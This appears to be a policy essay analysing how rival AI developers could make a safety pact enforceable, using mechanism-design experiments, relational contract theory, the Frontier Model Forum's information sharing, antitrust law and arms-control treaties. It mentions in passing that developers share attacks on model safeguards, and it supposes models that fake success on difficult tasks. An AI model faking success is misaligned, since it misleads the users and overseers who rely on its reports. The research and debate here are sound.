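Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested the three-stage game on 348 students in Melbourne. A container was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer and the seller each saw the color of a ball drawn from it, which indicated the value. The buyer then announced a value, and the price was half of it. The seller could challenge any announcement. A challenged buyer was fined 25 and then chose whether to buy at a test price, which was 25 after an announcement of 20 and 75 after an announcement of 70. Each student played ten rounds in which the balls were always right and ten in which they were wrong either 5% or 10% of the time.

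| How often the balls were wrong | Buyers who announced 20 after seeing a sign of 70 |
|---|---|
| Never | 30.8% |
| 5% of the time | 45.9% |
| 10% of the time | 52.2% |

The lies in the first row are surprising because the later stages worked almost perfectly. When the balls were always right, sellers challenged 93.4% of the lies and only about 4% of truthful announcements of 70. In another experiment, where the balls were wrong 1% of the time, buyers lied about as often as when the balls were wrong 5% of the time.

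Buyers lied mainly because they feared that sellers would challenge truthful announcements. In a follow-up with 90 people, buyers estimated the chance of this at 30.4% on average, when it was 9.1%, and the chance that a seller would challenge a lie at 58.7%, when it was 85%. A buyer who truthfully announces 70 makes 35 without a challenge and loses 25 with one. A buyer who lies makes 60 without a challenge and 20 with one. At the actual rates, telling the truth paid about 29.5 on average and lying paid 26. At the rates buyers expected, telling the truth would have paid about 17 and lying about 37. Most of the buyers who told the truth also believed that lying would pay more, so the game seems to have relied partly on their dislike of lying.

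The researchers then barred sellers from challenging an announcement of 70. In the second half of those sessions, lying fell to 7.1% when the balls were always accurate and to 27% when they were wrong 10% of the time. A pact should likewise bar South from challenging North further once North has admitted the worst breach on the list and paid for it. This remedy works only where one side's report is enough.

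*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found that spite is another weakness. The large fines made liars so angry at legitimate challenges that they retaliated by refusing the test, even though refusing cost them money. Sellers became reluctant to challenge. In the 2014 version, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, most participants opted out of the procedure when they had the choice.

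The textbook example is very vulnerable to retaliation. A buyer who lied about a good worth 14 loses 1 more by refusing the test, but the refusal costs the seller 17, so hurting the seller costs the buyer about 6 cents per dollar. According to the Melbourne researchers, estimates from the 2014 data suggest that people would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the challenger's money. They had set their own payments so that retaliation cost 60 cents per dollar, which is probably why they saw so little of it. In an *Online Appendix* (2021) to their paper, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening prove that every game of this type fails for some mixture of vengeful and forgiving players. The pact's inspection test is less vulnerable to spite, because a guilty North that insisted on an inspection would lose an extra $60 million on average to cost South $10 million.

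Both lines of research led to fixes. Fehr and his coauthors designed a game that makes sellers angry exactly when they ought to challenge, and it achieved high rates of truth-telling. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, developed a two-stage procedure in which the parties report simultaneously. This probably helps because the seller reports without first hearing an announcement that could make it doubt its own evidence. In their experiments, the procedure worked well whether or not the parties had doubts about the value, and it encouraged both sides to invest efficiently. It also outperformed several earlier designs, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

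The 2012 theorem still holds, so the procedure presumably works under a narrower range of doubts than the theorem covers. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* lists finding simple, finite procedures for parties with incomplete information as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Developers as witnesses

Students playing for about 50 Australian dollars are a rough guide to how large companies would behave. Maskin suggested to the Melbourne researchers that parties who design their own contract would talk through how to play it, which should reduce the fear of irrational challenges. Developers would also have lawyers to work out the payoffs, but lawyers can't remove South's uncertainty about North. A company's leaders may also be at least as vengeful as students after a rival accuses them in front of their investors.

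The developers would also have to set aside large sums. In the example above, North must keep $230 million in escrow, $200 million for the penalty and $30 million for its own challenges to South. A developer that could gain $96 million by cheating, as in the earlier example of releasing a model a week early, would need about $440 million. It would have to lock up this money in advance instead of spending it on chips, and a court might refuse to enforce forfeits this large.

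Malicious accusations are a more serious problem. In the models, a false challenge is a mistake that costs the challenger money, but between rivals it may be profitable. An innocent North might have to assign its best engineers to an inspection for weeks, and a delay to its next model could easily be worth more to South than the $27.5 million that a false challenge costs. Raising the forfeit to $100 million would discourage this, but South would then need to be about 82% sure before an honest challenge was profitable, and few rivals could be that sure. Making inspections less disruptive would be better, for example by having an evaluator who already works inside North carry them out.

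Developers could also lie together. Suppose a government wants each company to spend 8 on safety, because accidents also hurt people outside both companies. In the earlier spending model, the companies get 8 each if both spend 8, and 12.5 each if both spend 5. Both would like to spend 5 and report 8. South could earn a reward by exposing North, but North could then expose South, so each has reason to stay quiet.

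*Repeated Nash Implementation* studies reporters who interact repeatedly. If their dealings have a known end, or the reporters are impatient, a designer can deter collusion, partly by compensating whoever stops colluding. If patient reporters deal with one another indefinitely, the designer can enforce only outcomes that the reporters couldn't all improve on. Spending of 5 is such an outcome but spending of 8 isn't, so a message game between two long-lived developers might protect them from each other without protecting the public.

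An embedded evaluator could break the collusion, because it sees the records and gains nothing from low spending. But the two companies would outvote it under a majority rule, so the pact would have to let the evaluator's report trigger an inspection even when both companies deny a breach.

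## Can trust and enforceable information-sharing do the work of proof?

Unlike message games, which need an arbitrator who can collect fines, a relational contract needs no outside enforcer, because each party keeps its promise so that the other will continue to cooperate. Even if South cannot prove that North has cut its safety spending, it can respond by cutting its own, and North may keep its promise to avoid that.

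Suppose that cheating brings a company a single gain G and then costs it L in every later period, because its partner has stopped cooperating. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar next period. The company keeps its promise if

G ≤ L × δ / (1 − δ).

If breaking the pact gains a company 50 once but loses it 10 in every later period, δ has to be at least 0.833 for cooperation to hold. A company with a δ of 0.95 would value the lost cooperation at 190, so a gain of 50 wouldn't tempt it.

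AI developers can't count on dealing with each other that long, though. One might buy another, run out of money, or get so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. If there is a 30% chance each period that the rivalry ends, a dollar next period is worth only 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 today. Future cooperation is then worth about 20, so the threat of losing it deters only gains up to that amount. A known end date would be worse. If both companies knew that 2028 was their last year as rivals, neither would keep its promise in 2028, so neither would have a reason to keep it in 2027, and so on back to the present.

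Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that a similar limit applies to much richer informal contracts, in which the parties promise bonuses for results that no court can check. They can't credibly promise more than the future of their relationship is worth. Halac (2012) studies relationships in which some parties don't know that value. South could easily be in this position, since only North knows how close it is to a lead that would make South's cooperation worthless.

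### Formal terms can replace trust or add to it

In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) asked how informal promises work alongside enforceable ones. In their model, a firm and a worker both see what the worker has contributed, but neither can prove it. The firm promises a bonus for good work, but each year it could claim the work was bad and keep the money. It can also sign an enforceable contract based on an imperfect measure, such as the number of units the worker makes.

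In an earlier version of the article (1993), they showed that no informal bonus is possible if the enforceable measure is nearly perfect, because a firm that breaks its word can fall back on the enforceable contract and lose little. In other cases, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger informal bonus.

The first of these results could apply to North and South. In the earlier spending model, each gets 12.5 a year if both spend 5 on safety. A company that drops to 2 gains 4.5 once and then loses 4.5 in every later year. Even with the 30% chance of an ending, those later losses are worth about 9 and outweigh the one-time gain, so trust alone can keep both companies spending 5.

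Now suppose auditors learn to prove any spending below 4, and a court will enforce a floor of 4 whatever else happens between the companies. North can gain only 2.5 by slipping from 5 to 4. But once trust has broken down, both companies still spend 4 and each still gets 12, so North loses only 0.5 a year, a loss worth about 1 today. North therefore slips, and no informal promise to spend more than 4 would survive. Each company loses 0.5 a year because of the floor, which is a small loss if they weren't sure they could trust each other in the first place.

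In principle, the floor could lapse whenever the informal pact broke down, which would restore the full threat. But both companies would then rather have the floor than nothing, so they would probably sign it again.

A penalty for proven cheating works differently, because it doesn't give the cheat a better alternative to cooperation. Ola Kvaløy and Trond Olsen's 2009 model lets the parties to a relational contract decide how much to invest in making performance provable. If the company gains 50 by cheating and values the lost cooperation at 20, an expected penalty of 30 offsets the rest of the gain. With a penalty of 200, that requires a 15% chance of proof. Without any trust, the chance would have to be 25%.

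### Punishing the innocent

So far South has known exactly what North spends. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, examined a cartel that must enforce its own agreement when demand is uncertain. The members can't see how much the others sell. They see only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats or if customers buy less. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, they all compete hard for a while and then go back to cooperating. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so falls in demand cause all the price wars, but everybody would cheat if there were no price wars.

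A pact could break down in the same way. Suppose each company again notices cheating 80% of the time and wrongly suspects an honest rival 10% of the time, and that any suspicion sends both back to spending 2 for a while. Even if both were honest, at least one would suspect the other in 19% of years. At a discount factor of 0.95, deterring cheating would require three years of punishment after each suspicion, and the companies would spend more than a third of their time in punishment. With the 30% chance of an ending, no length of punishment would deter cheating, because mistaken suspicions would destroy too much of the pact's value.

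Cartels found a less wasteful method. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) analyzes firms that know one another's sales but not one another's prices, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. Such a cartel couldn't survive by punishing every member alike, but it could if firms that sold more than their quota compensated those that sold less. In the pact, a company under suspicion could pay the other about 10, and both could go on spending 5. That would deter cheating even with the 30% chance of an ending. But South would then profit from claiming to suspect North. Every cartel member could see the sales figures, and North and South would need an equivalent.

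### Contracts that enforce the exchange of information

Companies that do research together have the same difficulty in judging each other, and many have dealt with it by contract. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010), in *Braiding*, describe what they call braided contracts, which make the exchange of information enforceable and leave the uncertain result to trust. Their examples include a five-year agreement from 2001 for the tractor maker Deere to buy fuel filters and injection nozzles from Stanadyne, and a 1999 research agreement between the drug companies Warner-Lambert and Ligand.

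They go through one contract clause by clause. In 1997 Bristol-Myers Squibb, a large drug company, agreed to fund a search for new drugs with Pharmacopeia, a small one that owned libraries of chemical compounds. The main terms were:

- Three people from each company sit on a committee that meets every quarter, approves each year's research plan and measures progress against benchmarks.
- Each company reports every quarter, discloses its inventions, and opens its laboratory and data to the other.
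- The committee has to be unanimous. If it can't agree, a senior vice president from each company takes over, and then the two chief executives. If they fail too, Bristol-Myers Squibb can stop funding the work, but it has to pay a fee.
- Bristol-Myers Squibb may develop whatever the search turns up, and pays royalties. If it doesn't pursue a compound diligently, Pharmacopeia can end the licenses and negotiate for the technology it needs to continue.

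Neither company promised that the project would produce a drug. Gilson and colleagues explain that a court will step in only against blatant cheating, such as refusing to exchange information or secretly passing it to a competitor. Each side has to trust the other to work hard on the project.

The exchange builds that trust in two ways. Scientists who look at each other's data every quarter can tell bad luck from laziness, so they punish fewer innocent failures. They also learn what the other company is good at and how it behaves when something goes wrong. This knowledge is of little use with any other partner, so a company loses more by replacing its partner as the project goes on, which raises L in the formula. For the company that could gain 50 by cheating, with the 30% chance of an ending, L would have to reach about 25 a period. The unanimity rule also helps, because people who have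 to explain a dispute to an impatient chief executive have a reason to settle it themselves.

Gilson and colleagues argue that a tougher contract could work less well. They cite an experiment in which day care centers began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of extra care. Heavy damages can also keep a company from admitting that it is behind schedule, and then its partner can't help.

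Courts have often intervened in these arrangements only to protect the exchange of information. In *Eli Lilly v. Emisphere* (2006), a federal court found that Lilly had used Emisphere's drug-delivery technology in its own secret projects, and upheld Emisphere's decision to end their agreements. Courts also enforce promises to negotiate in good faith without forcing anyone to complete the deal. But Gilson and colleagues worry that judges who focus on good faith are tempted to award too much, which would discourage companies from starting talks.

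Other scholars doubt that braiding is so common or so simple. In a review for Jotwell, Scott describes an article by Matthew Jennejohn as a critique of the theory. Jennejohn found that many research alliances lack the clauses the theory would lead one to expect. He thinks partners face several problems at once, not just cheating, and that courts use several legal doctrines to deal with them. *Braided Agreements and the New Frontiers of Relational Contract Theory* (Jennejohn 2020) returns to the subject with evidence on how parties negotiate early agreements in defense procurement. His point that partners face several problems matters for a pact, because more meetings with South won't help if North shares little because it fears hackers or isn't sure what the law allows.

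Hadfield and Bozovic (2012), in *Scaffolding*, offer another explanation of why companies write contracts that they don't expect to enforce. They found that businesses in innovative industries, like businesses elsewhere, rely on reputation and repeat dealing and rarely go to court. Yet the innovative ones use formal documents and lawyers much more. Hadfield and Bozovic argue that the documents give both sides a common way to decide what counts as a breach. That could be very useful to AI developers. If a pact required them to report every "incident", for example, a rival with a broader definition could mistake an honest report for a breach.

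### What developers share already

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI developers set up in 2023, runs the most formal exchange. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. By February 2026 the members had exchanged security flaws, collections of attacks on safeguards and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

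Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these purposes and stresses that companies stop sharing useful information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping a competitor. The Forum's director described the arrangement to Congress as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The agreement's full text isn't public, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Forum has disclosed little about how it works.

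The braided contract between Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pharmacopeia required them to share information, whereas the Forum's members choose what to share, and the firmest terms of their agreement restrict what the recipient does with it. A member that kept a dangerous discovery to itself would apparently not breach the agreement. The three subjects it covers also exclude how much each developer spends on safety, which is what North and South most need to know about each other.

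OpenAI and Anthropic went further in one respect in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Felstead cites this as an example of rivals testing each other directly. Because the models were already on the market, an outsider could repeat many of the tests, so the results were closer to verifiable than most of what the Forum's members exchange. But the exercise was a pilot, and neither company had to test again. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to build competing products with it. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

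In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. He compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Kitson (2026) reports this in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg, and mentions no duties, deadlines or penalties.

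| Arrangement | What the companies exchange | What a court could enforce | What depends on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pharmacopeia, 1997 | Reports, inventions, laboratory visits | The exchange itself, and blatant misuse | Effort, and whether a drug results |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Possibly the limits on use | Whether a member shares anything |
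| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Test results on public models | The ordinary terms for using each model | Whether they test again |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 2026 | Not public | Nothing that is public | Apparently everything |

### A braided pact between North and South

North and South could copy more of the drug companies' contract. Each could send three people to a committee that meets every quarter. Before each meeting, each company would deliver its job log totals, test results and a list of incidents, and an evaluator already working inside the company would confirm them. A court or arbitrator would punish a company for failing to report, reporting falsely, or using a report for anything but safety, but wouldn't decide whether either company's safety work was good enough.

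These reports could rescue the pact by making private facts observable, even if they didn't necessarily make them verifiable. Suppose they cut the chance that a company wrongly suspects an honest rival from 10% to 2% a year, and raise the chance that it notices real cheating from 80% to 90%. Three years of punishment would then be long enough even with the 30% chance of an ending, whereas no length was enough before. Honest companies would spend only about a tenth of their time in punishment.

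All of this depends on the reports being true. A drug company can check its partner's reports by visiting the laboratory, but North is unlikely to let South's engineers read its logs. The pact therefore needs some proof that the reports are true, either from the evaluator or from hardware that records which jobs ran. This requires much less than proving that North's safeguards were reasonable.

### What would hold competitors together?

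Switching costs are harder to reproduce in a safety pact. If Bristol-Myers Squibb drops Pharmacopeia, it has to find another partner and start learning again. North doesn't need to replace South, because it buys nothing from South and would be happy to see it fail. North can also use what it has learned about South's strengths and weaknesses to compete against it.

The best substitute for proof is probably a steady flow of information that goes out of date. A company that leaves the pact can keep the warnings it has received, but they soon lose their value because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. The same is true of a shared set of tests if members keep replacing the questions. A shared archive that stayed useful for years would give members less reason to stay, since a company could copy it and leave. Large customers or insurers could also discourage companies from leaving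 by asking for membership, as could a deposit that a company loses if it leaves without notice.

Sharing can also make cheating more attractive. Suppose a stream of information is worth k a year to South's safety work, and South could also misuse it once for a commercial gain of m. The stream adds k to what South loses by cheating and m to what it gains. So it strengthens the pact only if

m < k × δ / (1 − δ).

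At a discount factor of 0.95, information can be worth up to 19 times as much to South's products as it is worth to South's safety each year and still pass. With the 30% chance of an ending, the limit falls to about twice. A warning about a new attack passes easily, because South can do little else with it. Details of how North trains its models would fail.

Limits on use can help only if somebody can detect misuse. The Forum's list allows members to use shared information to create training data that fixes known safety gaps, but the same data might make a model better at following instructions, which customers also like. Once South's engineers have understood a method, it would be very hard for South to stop them from applying it elsewhere, or for North to prove that they had.

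A developer may withhold a safety method even from a rival it trusts, because sharing would make the rival more competitive. Suppose North finds a way to stop its models from faking success on difficult tasks. If South adopted it, North would gain 3 a year because South would have fewer accidents, but lose 5 a year because South would have a better product. North would therefore keep the method to itself, as a voluntary agreement would allow. A price agreed in advance would solve this if South paid more than 2 a year. A delay might also work if North's commercial advantage would last only six months anyway. North could then share the method after six months with little loss, but until then South's customers would be using models that still fake success.

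## What changes when there are several parties and no court to turn to?

The braided pact had two members and a court that would punish false reports. A real pact would need at least half a dozen developers, and an American court might refuse to enforce it. Safety pacts also strain contract theorists' usual assumptions that damages can repay a victim, that an agreement is good if it suits those who signed it, and that outsiders can't undermine it.

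### More than two members

Suppose a third developer, East, joins the earlier spending model, so that each unit of a company's safety spending brings 2 to that company and 3 to each rival. Acting alone, each company still spends 2. The level that is best for the group rises from 5 to 8, because the spending now helps one more company. Keeping the promise also costs more, because a company that drops back to 2 now gains 18, compared with 4.5 in the two-company pact.

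Retaliation also becomes less targeted. If North cheats and South responds by cutting its own spending from 8 to 2, North and East each lose 18, even though East kept its word. The cut saves South 18, so East can't easily tell whether South is punishing North or using North's cheating as an excuse to spend less.

The members could punish North alone, by taking it to arbitration or cutting it off from shared warnings, but then somebody has to bear the cost. Suppose a case against North costs $6 million and is worth $4 million to each of four rivals because it deters cheating. Together they would gain $10 million after paying for the case, but a rival that paid for it alone would lose $2 million, so each waits for another to do it. In economists' terms, the deterrence is a public good, because every rival benefits from it whoever pays. A common fund that pays for cases would solve this problem.

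Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies groups in which only the joint result can be measured. Suppose that the three companies can infer from accident rates how much they spend in total, but not how much each spends. The pact sets a target of 24, or 8 each, and fines the companies if the total falls short. If the fines stay within the group, any money one company pays goes to another, so for any given shortfall at least one company loses nothing. That company could cause the shortfall, save money and go unpunished. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the money within the group gives every member the full incentive to do its part.

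The money therefore has to leave the group. Each company could pay slightly more than 18 to an outside research fund whenever the total missed the target. But companies that complied would also pay, and all three would want to cancel the payments once they came due. If South expects North to cheat, it may as well cheat too, since it would be fined either way.

Auditing each company separately avoids these problems, because a panel that knows who underspent can fine that company and give the money to the others. In a two-company pact, South can work out North's spending by subtracting its own from the total, but with three or more members it can't tell how much each of the others spent. Contract theorists' prediction that parties will rely on measurable terms still holds, but the pact needs a separate measure of each company's spending.

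More members make cheating easier to notice. If each of five rivals independently has a 30% chance of spotting a breach, at least one will spot it 83% of the time. But if each also wrongly suspects an honest company 5% of the time, at least one will do so 23% of the time. If the pact required two rivals to report a suspicion before it ordered an inspection, it would catch 47% of breaches and raise false alarms about 2% of the time, which is better on both counts than relying on one rival. Actual rivals hear the same rumors, so the improvement would be smaller. The message games described earlier also work better with three or more reporters.

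### When the pact itself may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts generally won't enforce contracts that violate it. If North broke the pact and South sued, North could argue that the pact was illegal.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including most agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause could be condemned this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the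 public.

Felstead finds that the risk depends on the design of the pause. A company that decides alone to pause has made no agreement and runs little risk. Separate contracts with one shared auditor, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, are easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that would let South rely on North's promise would also help a plaintiff prove to a jury that an agreement exists.

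### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the first lawsuit on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in federal court in Northern California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim, that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want to represent paying users nationwide, and they ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

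The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' endorsements as acceptance. It also cites:

- A statement from July in which executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.
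- A working group of company representatives that allegedly met regularly from July onward.
- Altman's remark, two days after the essay, that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".
- OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with the other two for several weeks.

Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI needn't wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs also present the waiver request in their complaint as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

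An understanding that no court would enforce as a contract can still be an illegal agreement under antitrust law if the companies knowingly committed themselves to a common plan. But companies may behave alike, or praise one another's ideas, without agreeing to anything. The defendants' best argument is probably that endorsing an essay is not a commitment.

The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show a loss. They say subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. Levine notes that the complaint concedes the effect hasn't yet reached any product but argues that the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and release.

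The damages could still be very large. Suppose a jury found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less per month to 50 million people for a year. They would have lost $1.2 billion, which would be tripled to $3.6 billion, and they could collect all of it from any one defendant. That is 1,200 times the largest fine per violation in the Illinois safety law. A company could therefore risk far more by coordinating on safety than by neglecting it.

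*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may lobby for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to private deals between powerful companies is itself dangerous.

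As of October 3, all four companies had received the complaint but hadn't responded, and no judge had certified the class or ruled on the claim. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court set the first case conference for December 23.

### Should the companies get an exemption?

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Talking about safety and jointly limiting products carry very different legal risks, so a person could reasonably support the waiver and oppose the exemption.

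The administration's term "moat-digging" means building barriers against new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, made the same objection on September 15. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He argued that the regulation would keep newcomers out and protect established companies.

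Congress is divided over an antitrust exemption for AI. Some senators had tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one.

Other critics think the companies don't need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already offers several routes to safety coordination, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to its contributors in November, and one position it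 offered them was that courts can already recognize genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

Felstead argues for clearer protection because a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a long case as well as the chance of losing it. Years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general could deter companies from cooperation that a court would eventually allow. He and Miller may both be right, because Miller discusses joint safety work in general and Felstead mainly discusses a pause.

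An agency's waiver would give limited protection, because an FTC promise not to sue doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up gasoline to support prices, although they argued that federal officials had known of and approved the program. The White House Accord therefore probably doesn't protect its signatories if their regular meetings turn to limiting products.

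Congress could protect developers from antitrust liability. The Defense Production Act already provides an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, but Congress wrote that law to keep the country supplied in emergencies, so it is an awkward fit for a slowdown. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he thinks such a law is unlikely soon. He also suggests new federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department had already opened a public inquiry into that subject.

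### Harm to people who signed nothing

Suppose skipping a test saves North $100 million and costs South $20 million. It also exposes the public to a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. Ordinary contract damages compensate only South, so North still gains $80 million by skipping the test. The usual prediction that adequate damages will make a party comply fails here, because no company could pay for the disaster afterwards. The pact therefore has to penalize skipping the test, whether or not a disaster follows.

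An outsider can sue under a contract if the parties meant it to benefit that outsider. A pact could give that right to a public agency, which would have no commercial reason to drop the case. Another model is American nuclear power, where every operator has to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's insurance. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor. Since 1979, operators have also reviewed one another's plants through a joint institute. But they mostly served different regions, so they had less to lose by helping one another than AI developers would.

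The public also has no say when the members change their agreement. In the earlier example, two companies would rather spend 5 than the 8 a government wants. If they could amend the pact, they wouldn't need to lie. Each would gain 4.5 by changing the 8 to 5, and if each unit of spending is worth 3 to the public, the public would lose 18. Economists usually count renegotiation as an improvement once events have unfolded, because both sides agree to it. They worry mainly that it weakens incentives beforehand, but here it does harm at both stages. The pact could require a regulator's consent to any amendment that weakens it, and require that proposed changes be published in advance.

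The subscribers in *Buist* are also outsiders, but they complain of too much restraint, while accident victims would suffer from too little. Neither group has a say in a private pact. Felstead notes that the worst AI risks are "borne largely by people who are not parties to any transaction", and thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward a closely monitored pause. The opposite conclusion is also reasonable, because companies that bear little of the harm are poor judges of how much restraint the public needs.

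### Developers who stay outside

The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, which no world government can force countries to join. In a 1994 paper, he defined a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

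The spending model gives the same result. Suppose there are six developers, and pact members choose the spending that is best for them as a group. Outsiders spend 2. Without a pact, each developer gets 32.

| Members | Spending by each member | Each member's payoff | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 36.5 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 11 | 72.5 | 86 |
| 6 | 17 | 144.5 | 212 |

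A pact that included all six would be best for the group, but each company would gain by leaving it and still benefiting from the others' safety work. The largest pact that no member would gain by leaving has three members and provides about a third of the possible benefit. The example assumes that the companies decide only once. Companies that deal with one another for years might sustain a larger pact if they value future cooperation enough.

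Barrett credited the success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, partly to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. These made membership valuable in itself, and almost every country joined. But AI developers that agreed not to deal with outsiders could face a second antitrust case, this time for a boycott. A government could create the same incentive with less legal risk by buying models only from members. Members could also share warnings about attacks only with one another, but withholding them would leave outsiders' users less safe.

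Some developers would stay out whatever the incentives. A Chinese company may care little about American government contracts, and its own government might forbid it to admit foreign auditors. Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, can't withdraw a model after a failed test. Some startups may be founded only after the others have signed. If outsiders are close behind, members who slow down lose their lead without making the world much safer, so a pact might need a clause releasing them when an outsider comes within a stated distance. If outsiders are far behind, members can slow down more without losing their lead, but they can also more easily use the pact to keep newcomers out.

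### Treaties without a judge

Parties to an arms-control treaty have no court to enforce it, so they rely on what they can observe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. They didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't count, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile. This fits contract theory's predictions that parties will limit what they can measure and then shift their effort to whatever the agreement leaves out.

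The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to observe. A pact could similarly forbid members to disguise jobs in their logs. Companies need such a rule more than governments do, because they have no spy satellites of their own and can't lawfully break into a rival's systems.

In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defense didn't allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The Americans refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. American officials only had to be sure enough of the breach themselves to withhold something the Soviets wanted, because there was no court whose standard of proof they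 had to meet.

In a larger pact, South also needs to convince the other members. It could retaliate against North on its own suspicion, but East would want to see an auditor's finding before joining in. The United States faced a similar problem from 2014, when it accused Russia of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles. It held back much of its evidence to protect its sources, and worked for years to persuade its allies before it left the treaty in 2019. Proof therefore still matters without a court, but it has to convince other members, customers and governments instead of a judge.

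Members may also be reluctant to accuse one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, yet no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser risks embarrassment and retaliation, while all members share the benefit. It is therefore safer for a pact to rely on routine inspections, which nobody has to request, than on the challenge procedures that work well in theory.

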